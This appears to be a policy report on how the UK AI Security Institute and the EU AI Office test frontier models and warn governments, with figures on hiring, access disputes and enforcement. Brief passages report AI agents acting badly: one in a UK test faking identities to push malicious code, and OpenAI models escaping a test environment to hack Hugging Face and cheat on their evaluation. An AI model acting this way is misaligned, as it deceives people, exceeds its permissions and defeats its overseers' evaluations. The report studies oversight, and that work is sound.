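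The taskforce's expert advisory board brought together AI researchers and national security officials. Its first seven members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Matt Clifford, then chair of ARIA, was vice-chair. None of the seven worked for a leading AI developer, although Blair and Hague had wanted the government to prioritise advice from those companies.

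### Hiring the specialists

The progress reports record how the research team grew in its first year.

| Date | Research team | Combined experience of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | Number not given | More than 50 years |
| 30 October 2023 | Three times September's capacity | 150 years |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 researchers | 168 years |
| 20 May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | Not given |

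In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) calls the team's combined years of experience its core performance measure. This total is easy to count, but a few veterans can raise it a lot, and it does not show whether the team improved any government decision.

The taskforce grew quickly at first, partly because it did not rely on conventional appointments. Yarin Gal, its first research director, kept his post at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment. Outside organisations, including the group now called METR, helped assess the models, and the taskforce had more than 20 such partners by February 2024.

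It also paid well by government standards. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reports that the first job adverts after it became a permanent institute offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. By 2026 the top salary had risen only 7%, to £145,000.

The most important hiring exemption came later. Candidates at AI companies often start work a week after applying, a speed that a civil service competition cannot match. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can legally exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the service justify it. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and the two worked out a system that the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls "Class Approvals".

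Under this system, the Commission approves a type of appointment in advance. AISI can then make a small number of these appointments without an open competition, provided the role and the selection process stay within agreed limits. Candidates still face several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors the appointments and publishes the exceptions it has approved for senior posts. It allowed AISI to make more of these appointments as AISI's reporting improved, and has since extended the system to other organisations.

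This freedom is much narrower than the one Blair and Hague proposed, because AISI had to show that it had used a small allowance properly before it received a larger one. It may also be more durable, since a regulator granted it under existing law and it does not depend on a particular prime minister. However, the Commission is describing its own scheme and gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how much time the scheme saved.

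To get computing power, the taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, part of a national computing resource for AI research (Hogarth, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, October 2023). According to Computer Weekly, the taskforce expected the machine to change the kinds of project its researchers could take on. By using a national machine, the taskforce avoided buying its own supercomputer, but it would have to share the capacity with academics.

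### What the companies had promised

Sunak obtained the promise of access in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. The agreed wording was "early or priority access", and TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how officials then had to work out what that meant. The companies could hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), install the model on secure government computers, or just send a link to a model running on their own machines.

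Officials asked for the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The companies refused because sharing the weights with one government would invite the same demand from others, and because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. Officials then found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

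When the government tested models on a company's computers, the company's staff might watch. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass the tests. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

AISI's testers do not type classified information into the models. They might ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argues that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. This is a sensible way to measure a model's capabilities, but testers need other methods to find out whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

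The negotiation set the pattern for later years. Officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing for deeper access, because AISI could not do its job without their cooperation.

### A permanent institute inside DSIT

In November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, which would have a broader mission and last longer. Nine AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The institute stayed inside DSIT, and no Act of Parliament made it a separate legal body.

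Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reports that the AI Safety Institute had started testing models before release by February 2024 and had tested 16 models by its first anniversary that November. At least three of these were frontier models that had not yet launched. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interprets his appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security.

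Estimates of AISI's size in 2026 differ. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the appointment of an AISI manager, describes growth over two years "from dozens to hundreds of staff". The two sources may count different groups of people. The New York Times also puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, which must cover several years, because DSIT's plans allocated it £60 million a year. AISI's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

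The table compares the taskforce's early position with AISI's in the first half of 2026.

| | Taskforce, 2023 | AISI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the prime minister | The chair reported to him jointly with the technology secretary | The chief technology officer also served as his AI adviser |
| Place in the department | Part of DSIT, with a director from No 10 | Part of DSIT, under its director general for AI |
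| Spending | Normal Treasury controls | Still a DSIT budget |
| Specialist hiring | Secondments, partners and ordinary appointments | Class Approvals for some posts |
| Access to models | Voluntary promise | Voluntary agreements and working relationships |

### How a test result reaches a minister

Ilott and Leung describe three main kinds of test. In automated tests, AISI asks a model hundreds of questions to get a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat try to get dangerous help from the model or break through its safeguards. In "human uplift" studies, AISI gives some novices or students access to a model and measures whether they do better at a potentially harmful task. AISI never certifies a model as safe. Irving says the science is too weak to rule out every danger, and that some necessary experiments can only take place inside the companies.

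The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares most of its results with government departments and the company that made the model. Companies often fix the weaknesses AISI finds, and AISI then tests again. When it launched its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, AISI said it had until then shared results mainly in private, but that the pace of development meant the public needed the information too. But the report combines results for many models, so it is hard to tell how a particular one performed.

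Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had joined from OpenAI in 2023. She provided a more direct route to the prime minister when she also became his AI adviser in August 2025. Keir Starmer could hear about a test from someone who understood how AISI had run it, without waiting for a submission to pass through several generalists. The pandemic had shown the value of such direct contact, because scientists who did not know what ministers were considering had modelled the wrong options. But the second role took some of Leung's time away from AISI, and it made the prime minister's view of AI depend heavily on one person's judgement.

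None of these routes obliges a minister to act. In early 2025 AISI was working on "capability thresholds", levels of performance that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. Agreeing thresholds in advance would make it harder for ministers to ignore a bad result, but only if they also decided what should happen when a model crossed one.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

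Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Six days later, AISI published results from two kinds of hacking test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes both.

In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a computer system. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

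Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate would matter if an attacker could keep trying. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%.

A failed attempt might alert the defenders of a real network, but AISI's simulation had no defenders, no monitoring tools and no penalty for being noticed. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* quotes Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, who praised AISI for bringing "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He compared Mythos to a brilliant striker who had so far played only against teams without a goalkeeper.

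On 15 April, two days after AISI published its results, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. It cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". Richard Horne, the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, published advice alongside the letter. In the following week, Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the warning on to operators of essential services, and Jarvis asked AI companies to help build national cyber defences.

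Eight days therefore passed between the company's announcement and the ministers' letter. If the length of hacking task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by only about 4% in eight days. This speed depended on the staff and machines already in place and on Anthropic's willingness to give AISI access to the model.

Anthropic had already announced the danger, and AISI checked the claim independently. Without that check, ministers would have had to rely on a company describing its own product, while critics such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier warned against exaggerating the threat. AISI could support the claim that the model was a real advance and also point out the limits of the evidence.

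The response was modest. The letter repeated familiar advice, which was probably reasonable because many companies had still not followed it, but businesses were free to ignore the letter. The Mythos case is therefore better evidence of how quickly AISI can inform ministers than of how well the government can act on that information.

### Anthropic and OpenAI hold models back, September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI before release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT described this as the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies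 were becoming protectionist.

Anthropic did not explain its decision and did not reply to questions from IT Pro, a technology news site. In its launch announcement, the company had said that only a group of US organisations had access to the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. AISI had moved to the centre of government that summer, and the Cabinet Office now spoke for it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the Cabinet Office said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September. He agreed that AI posed risks to national security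 but added that it could also help to keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official, who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the US review of GPT-6 Astra must have finished early enough for AISI to test it before release.

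According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. The request probably explains the decision on Mythos 5.1 as well, though neither Anthropic nor the White House confirmed this. Anthropic had reason to comply, since the US government had briefly used export controls in June to stop foreigners from using two of the company's models.

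The White House withdrew the request in October. The Straits Times reported this on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the same day that AISI would keep its early access. Narayan had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models but, asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

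### Whether AISI should have legal powers

The idea of giving AISI a legal basis arose soon after AISI was created. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they saw as a critical step towards "the power and independence" it needed. No bill had followed by the summer of 2026. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A minister in the Lords gave a similar answer that October.

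A law could protect AISI from sudden closure, as ARIA's Act protects ARIA. It could also require companies to submit models for testing and allow a regulator to delay or restrict a release if the results were bad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access and set conditions for release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's argument that AISI has excellent technical staff but is cut off from regulatory action.

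The September dispute is the best argument for compulsory access. On 8 July 2026 Narayan had defended the voluntary system by telling Parliament that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Within two months, this was no longer true of Anthropic. As early as May 2024, Research Professional News reported that a Commons committee had expressed "major concern" about AISI's lack of access to future models. A legal duty would also make AISI less anxious to please the companies. Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid wanting to preserve good relations "in a purely voluntary regime".

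But access would not be enough to prevent harm. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the exchange, in which the minister cited existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over chatbots. Such rules can punish or stop a harmful service, but they mostly take effect after release, which may be too late for a model that makes hacking easier.

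Supporters of the voluntary system can point to how much access companies have given without being compelled. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described joint work in which they had let AISI and its American counterpart examine their systems in depth. Companies facing a legal demand might hand over only what the law required and send their lawyers to the meetings.

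Drafting the law would also be difficult. In late July 2026 AISI ran 122 hacking tests on models that had internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. In ten of the runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing law would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also the tools, passwords and internet access that people give it. Because of the pacing problem, a definition written in 2026 could soon be out of date.

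The most serious objection is that most of the leading companies are American. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but this would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to US organisations. It could have applied to Claude Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models. Companies would then have had to choose between defying the White House and delaying their British launch, and many would probably have delayed. The delay would have harmed British users, but it would have kept models that AISI had not tested out of ordinary commercial use in the country.

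A legal duty would therefore improve AISI's position with publicly released models, but only an agreement with Washington could have secured access to Mythos 5.1, so the government needs that agreement whether or not it passes a law. The argument for also passing a law is that companies and the US government would know in advance what Britain required, and a minister would not have to renegotiate it in each dispute.

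### Whether AISI is too close to ministers

AISI's leaders have moved easily between testing models and advising politicians. Ilott came from Sunak's private office and became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists both AISI and "AI opportunities" among his responsibilities. Henry de Zoete, who became AISI's director in August 2026, had been Sunak's AI adviser and had led the work to set up AISI. He had returned to government five months earlier as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*).

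People with these connections know which decisions are coming and whom to call, which probably helped in April 2026. De Zoete has worked for governments of both main parties, so his appointment is hardly evidence of party favouritism. The greater risk is that ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain while also wanting AISI to find fault with those companies' products. When one official is responsible for both aims, an awkward result might stay private for longer or be published in softer language.

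AISI's public record gives some reassurance. It has reported major weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, and it disclosed the unauthorised actions of July 2026 even though they took place during its own tests. But outsiders can judge only what it publishes. The public learned from a newspaper rather than the government that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and De Zoete acknowledged it afterwards.

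MPs have also had difficulty questioning AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and received no confirmation until September, when AISI offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The change of director in August may partly explain the delay. A legal duty like ARIA's to publish an annual report could require AISI to list the models it tested before release and those it requested but did not receive.

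## The EU's AI Office and scientific panel: expert warning written into law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they suspect that an AI model is dangerous. Officials then have two weeks to decide whether to act, and they can use legal powers that AISI lacks. Those powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and by late November the Commission had not announced any alert.

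### The officials who receive the warning

Alerts go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent regulator. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has six units, whose staff include technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. One unit covers AI safety, another covers regulation, and the other four mostly promote research and the use of AI, for example in health care. The Office therefore has to both encourage the industry and regulate it. DSIT gave the same two tasks to the director general responsible for AISI.

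Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36. AISI's research team was about this size in its first year, but AISI does not have to enforce a law.

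### Sixty experts and their conflicts of interest

The European Commission chose the scientific panel through an open call for applications. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Candidates need up-to-date expertise in AI, its effects or another subject relevant to enforcement. If suitable people apply, the panel should include one to three members from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel.

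This gives every EU government a reason to trust the panel, but it limits recruitment from the countries where most of the leading AI companies are based. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from outside the 30 countries, one fewer than the maximum, and only two of the 11 are American. Another is Yoshua Bengio, who also advised the British taskforce. Most members of the panel work in universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland.

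During their term, members may not work for any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. A member who took a job like Matt Clifford's at Anthropic would no longer qualify for the panel. Members must also declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising, including those of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

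The ban is clear but narrow. It sets no waiting period, so someone could leave an AI company one month and join the panel the next. It also doesn't separate the panel from the Commission. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the members who lead each task and pays them only for work the Office has requested, so a member who drafts an alert on their own initiative does so unpaid.

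One member, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, was still on the panel's published list of members in November 2026, although the Office had made him its Lead Scientific Adviser by August. The ban on company ties does not cover a post at the Office, but someone in both positions could vote for an alert and then advise the officials who have to judge it.

### A qualified alert, step by step

The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out two grounds on which the panel can issue an alert. The first is reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The second is reason to suspect that a model belongs in the legal category of models with "systemic risk", whose makers have stricter duties, but has not been classified as one. The panel does not have to prove the danger in either case.

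If a few panel members see test results suggesting that a new model could attack hospital networks across Europe, they can start preparing an alert without waiting for a signal from government. SAGE's modellers lacked such a signal in early 2020.

The members might then need documents from the company. Only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a task, can ask for them, and at least a third of the panel (20 of the 60) must agree. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. If it agrees, it obtains the documents and shows them only to the rapporteur and the task's contributors (usually two). This protects the company, but most of the panel may have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence.

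An alert needs the support of a majority of all the panel's members, 31 out of 60. The European Commission justifies this threshold by pointing to the serious consequences an alert could have for a company. But the panel deliberately covers many fields, so if it had 12 specialists in cyberattacks and all of them were alarmed, they would still have to persuade 19 colleagues from other fields. Members who do not vote make a majority harder to reach. The regulation allows the panel to avoid this problem with a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline, but a single objector could still force a vote.

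The finished alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving it to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If officials ask for more information, the two weeks do not start until they have it. Before using its powers, the Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the national governments, but it does not need the Board's consent.

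An alert therefore forces officials to decide, but not to intervene. The explanatory text at the start of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but the binding article provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. Panel members would still get more feedback than SAGE's scientists did, because they would learn that officials had rejected a warning, though not necessarily why.

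If the Office decides to act, it can choose from these powers:

- demand documents and information from the company
- require access to the model and evaluate it, if necessary with the help of a panel member
- order the company to reduce the risk
- restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled
- fine the company.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

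The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, so an alert is useful mainly when officials have missed a danger or would prefer not to act on it.

### Changing the computing threshold

The stricter duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities". Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This gives companies a clear rule they can check before they finish a model.

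But training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. If the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell to a third each year, then after two years developers could match a model that had needed 10^25 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) raised this problem and added that developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Growing budgets cause the opposite problem, because more companies cross the fixed threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

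Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes it necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't need the full legislative process. The Commission consults experts from the member states, drafts the change and adopts it. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The drafting has no deadline, but the whole process could plausibly take six months to a year. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

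The second ground for an alert offers a quicker remedy. If the panel notices a highly capable model below the threshold, it can alert the Office, and the Commission can place that one model in the systemic-risk category. This makes an outdated threshold less dangerous, but only if the panel notices the model. The Office also relies heavily on companies to report their own computing use. In a November 2026 open letter, three campaign groups and several researchers and politicians urged the EU to build the capacity to check such claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

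### The first months of enforcement

The Commission had no right to demand access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because its powers to do so began only in August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson who promised to obtain access "if needed" once those powers took effect. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to its own new model voluntarily.

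A harder case came in July, about ten days before the powers took effect. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on their own evaluation. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act.

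The panel became involved on 9 October, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when it held a special meeting with Virkkunen to discuss models escaping human control. Its members then suggested questions for a further round of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The account, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert.

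The lack of an alert is not a sign that the procedure failed, because OpenAI had already disclosed the incident and an alert would have told officials little that was new. The procedure has not yet been tested on a danger that specialists notice before officials or the press do. If the panel had sent an alert that officials then closed, the public might not have heard about it, because the regulation does not explicitly require anyone to publish alerts.

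The incident also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times said the Hugging Face hack therefore fell in a murky area for enforcement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

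Virkkunen disagrees, and said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports. Her case is reasonable for models already on sale, because their makers must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, but weaker for a model that escapes before its release, when an outside check might be most valuable. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the point.

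### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, days before the Commission's powers began. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in decisions with serious consequences for people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates:

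| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in general | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Postponing the rules was probably better than enforcing them on time, because companies could not follow standards that did not exist. But the EU had promised protections by a fixed date without making sure that anyone could deliver them.

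The amendments left qualified alerts unchanged, but the AI Office now supervises more of the AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The same regulation calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, including permanent technical experts, but leaves staffing levels to the ordinary budget process.

### Fast decisions, slow preparation

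Once everything is in place, the EU's procedure can be quicker than an ordinary British spending approval, though creating the procedure took far longer. The table uses AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Office decides on a complete alert | 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| Parliament and Council consider a new threshold | 3–6 months | 1.6–2.4 times |
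| Commission chooses the panel | 11.5 months | 5.5 times |
| Act in force to start of enforcement powers | 24 months | 34 times |

Even this doesn't count the time spent drafting the Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. This is an unusually clear example of the pacing problem. AISI, which needed no new law, had been testing models before release for two and a half years by the time the Commission could compel a company to provide access.

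The panel's recruitment was slow, even compared with the rest of the Act. The call opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for Scientific Panel*. The Commission announced the members more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. AISI's Class Approvals show that a public body can hire specialists much faster and still keep safeguards, although checking 60 people's expertise, nationality and conflicts of interest does take time. The Commission now has a reserve list of qualified candidates, which should make replacing members quicker.

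Providers of the most advanced models had to follow the rules from August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish violations. Some of that year was useful to the companies and to the Office. Most providers signed a code of practice explaining how to comply, and officials held regular technical discussions with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and promises to use formal powers where they are not enough. Day to day, this resembles AISI's voluntary relationship with the companies, except that companies in Europe know an order or a fine could follow.

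That threat, like a British testing law, would have had little force over Mythos 5.1, which was not initially sold in Europe.

Critics doubt that the Commission is willing or able to use its powers. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving subject and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit in 2026.

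Virkkunen says that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds and that EU cybersecurity specialists support them. This fairly answers the charge that the Office lacks expertise, but not the concern that it has too few staff. Forty people must read the replies from more than 30 companies, evaluate new models and investigate incidents. If a qualified alert also arrived, some of them would have to drop other work to meet the two-week deadline, or delay the start of the two weeks by asking the panel for more information.

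## Repairing ordinary departments instead of working around them

The case against relying on special units starts from their size. AISI and the AI Office's safety unit are both small teams of specialists inside very large administrations. AISI employs somewhere between a hundred and a few hundred people, while the British civil service had about 520,000 staff in autumn 2025. Roughly 36,000 of those were policy officials, who draft most submissions to ministers.

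### Why one fast team is not enough

Most government decisions about AI concern its use in a particular service. The Department for Work and Pensions decides whether software should read letters from benefit claimants, hospitals decide whether it should examine scans, and councils choose tools to record case conversations. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs that most of the work of adopting AI "needs to be departmental-led". Responsibility for AI's dangers is spread in much the same way. Existing regulators oversee most uses of AI, and departments have to decide how to respond to AISI's findings.

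A quick warning therefore saves little time if the department that receives it is slow. AISI took six days to report on Claude Mythos Preview. If a department then took a year to buy the defences it needed, cutting the department's time by a tenth would save five weeks, while halving AISI's time would save only three days.

The department also needs someone who understands the warning. If nobody in the health department can judge what the result of a hacking test means for hospital networks, officials must either take AISI's word for it or ask AISI to do the analysis, which it cannot do for every department. A well-paid central unit can make this shortage worse by hiring away the few specialists departments have.

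The argument is that a central unit cannot make up for slow or poorly informed departments, which is not a reason to abolish AISI. Dividing 100 researchers among 20 departments would give each five, too few to test a frontier model. Munby herself saw a "real benefit" in concentrating responsibility for the government's own use of AI, because the technology was changing quickly and expertise was scarce.

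### How urgent work goes wrong

Ordinary departments often have to work fast, and they often do it badly. Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin (2025) examined why in *Rapid policy making*, for the Institute for Government. They surveyed 135 policy officials online, carried out 32 interviews with civil servants and research institutes, and held six workshops with officials from across Whitehall. They also reviewed academic research and drew on the institute's archive of interviews with former ministers. They studied work made urgent by things such as a scandal, a summit or a minister's wish for something to announce, and excluded emergencies, which have their own command structures.

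Unclear goals were a common problem. Officials often did not know what the minister wanted or who had the final say. The Green Homes Grant, a £2 billion voucher scheme for home improvements, was meant both to stimulate the economy quickly and to build a lasting market for energy efficiency. Combining these goals led to an unrealistic timetable, frustrated applicants and low take-up. Another team spent several months on a request from No 10, the prime minister's office, believing it had No 10's support, until No 10 intervened at the last moment. The team needed another month to persuade it.

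Ministers also wanted quick announcements, so officials settled early on familiar options and left the practical details for later. The coalition government published its plan for universal credit, a benefit that replaced several others, six months after taking office in 2010. The team did not involve technical and operational experts at first, and results improved significantly only after a reset brought them in. In 2022 the government opened skilled worker visas to care workers, with pace as "the number one criterion". The change eased staff shortages, but the Public Accounts Committee later concluded that it had increased the risk of exploitation.

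Hurried teams also exclude outsiders. One team changed legislation without consulting the organisations affected by the change. Those organisations threatened legal action, and the officials had to amend the legislation again in a week over the holidays. Writing rules for AI this way would be especially risky, because most of the people who could spot a mistake work outside government.

Dzimwasha and colleagues describe two further problems. Officials pushed ahead with thin evidence, and one team's health proposals were left out of a spending review as a result. Teams were also exhausted and often had the wrong mix of skills. One official reported working 65 hours a week for six months. On an animal welfare project, 17 of the original 20 staff had left by the end, taking their knowledge with them.

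The survey reached about 0.4% of policy officials. Dzimwasha and colleagues quote its respondents but do not report how many had experienced each problem or how they found the participants. Officials with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part, and someone who worked on a failed policy has a reason to blame the minister's haste. The study also has no comparison group of policies made slowly, many of which fail too. It therefore cannot show how common these problems are or how much harm speed alone causes. The accounts are still believable because officials from many departments described similar difficulties and parliamentary inquiries support some of the examples. None of the examples concerns the regulation or testing of AI.

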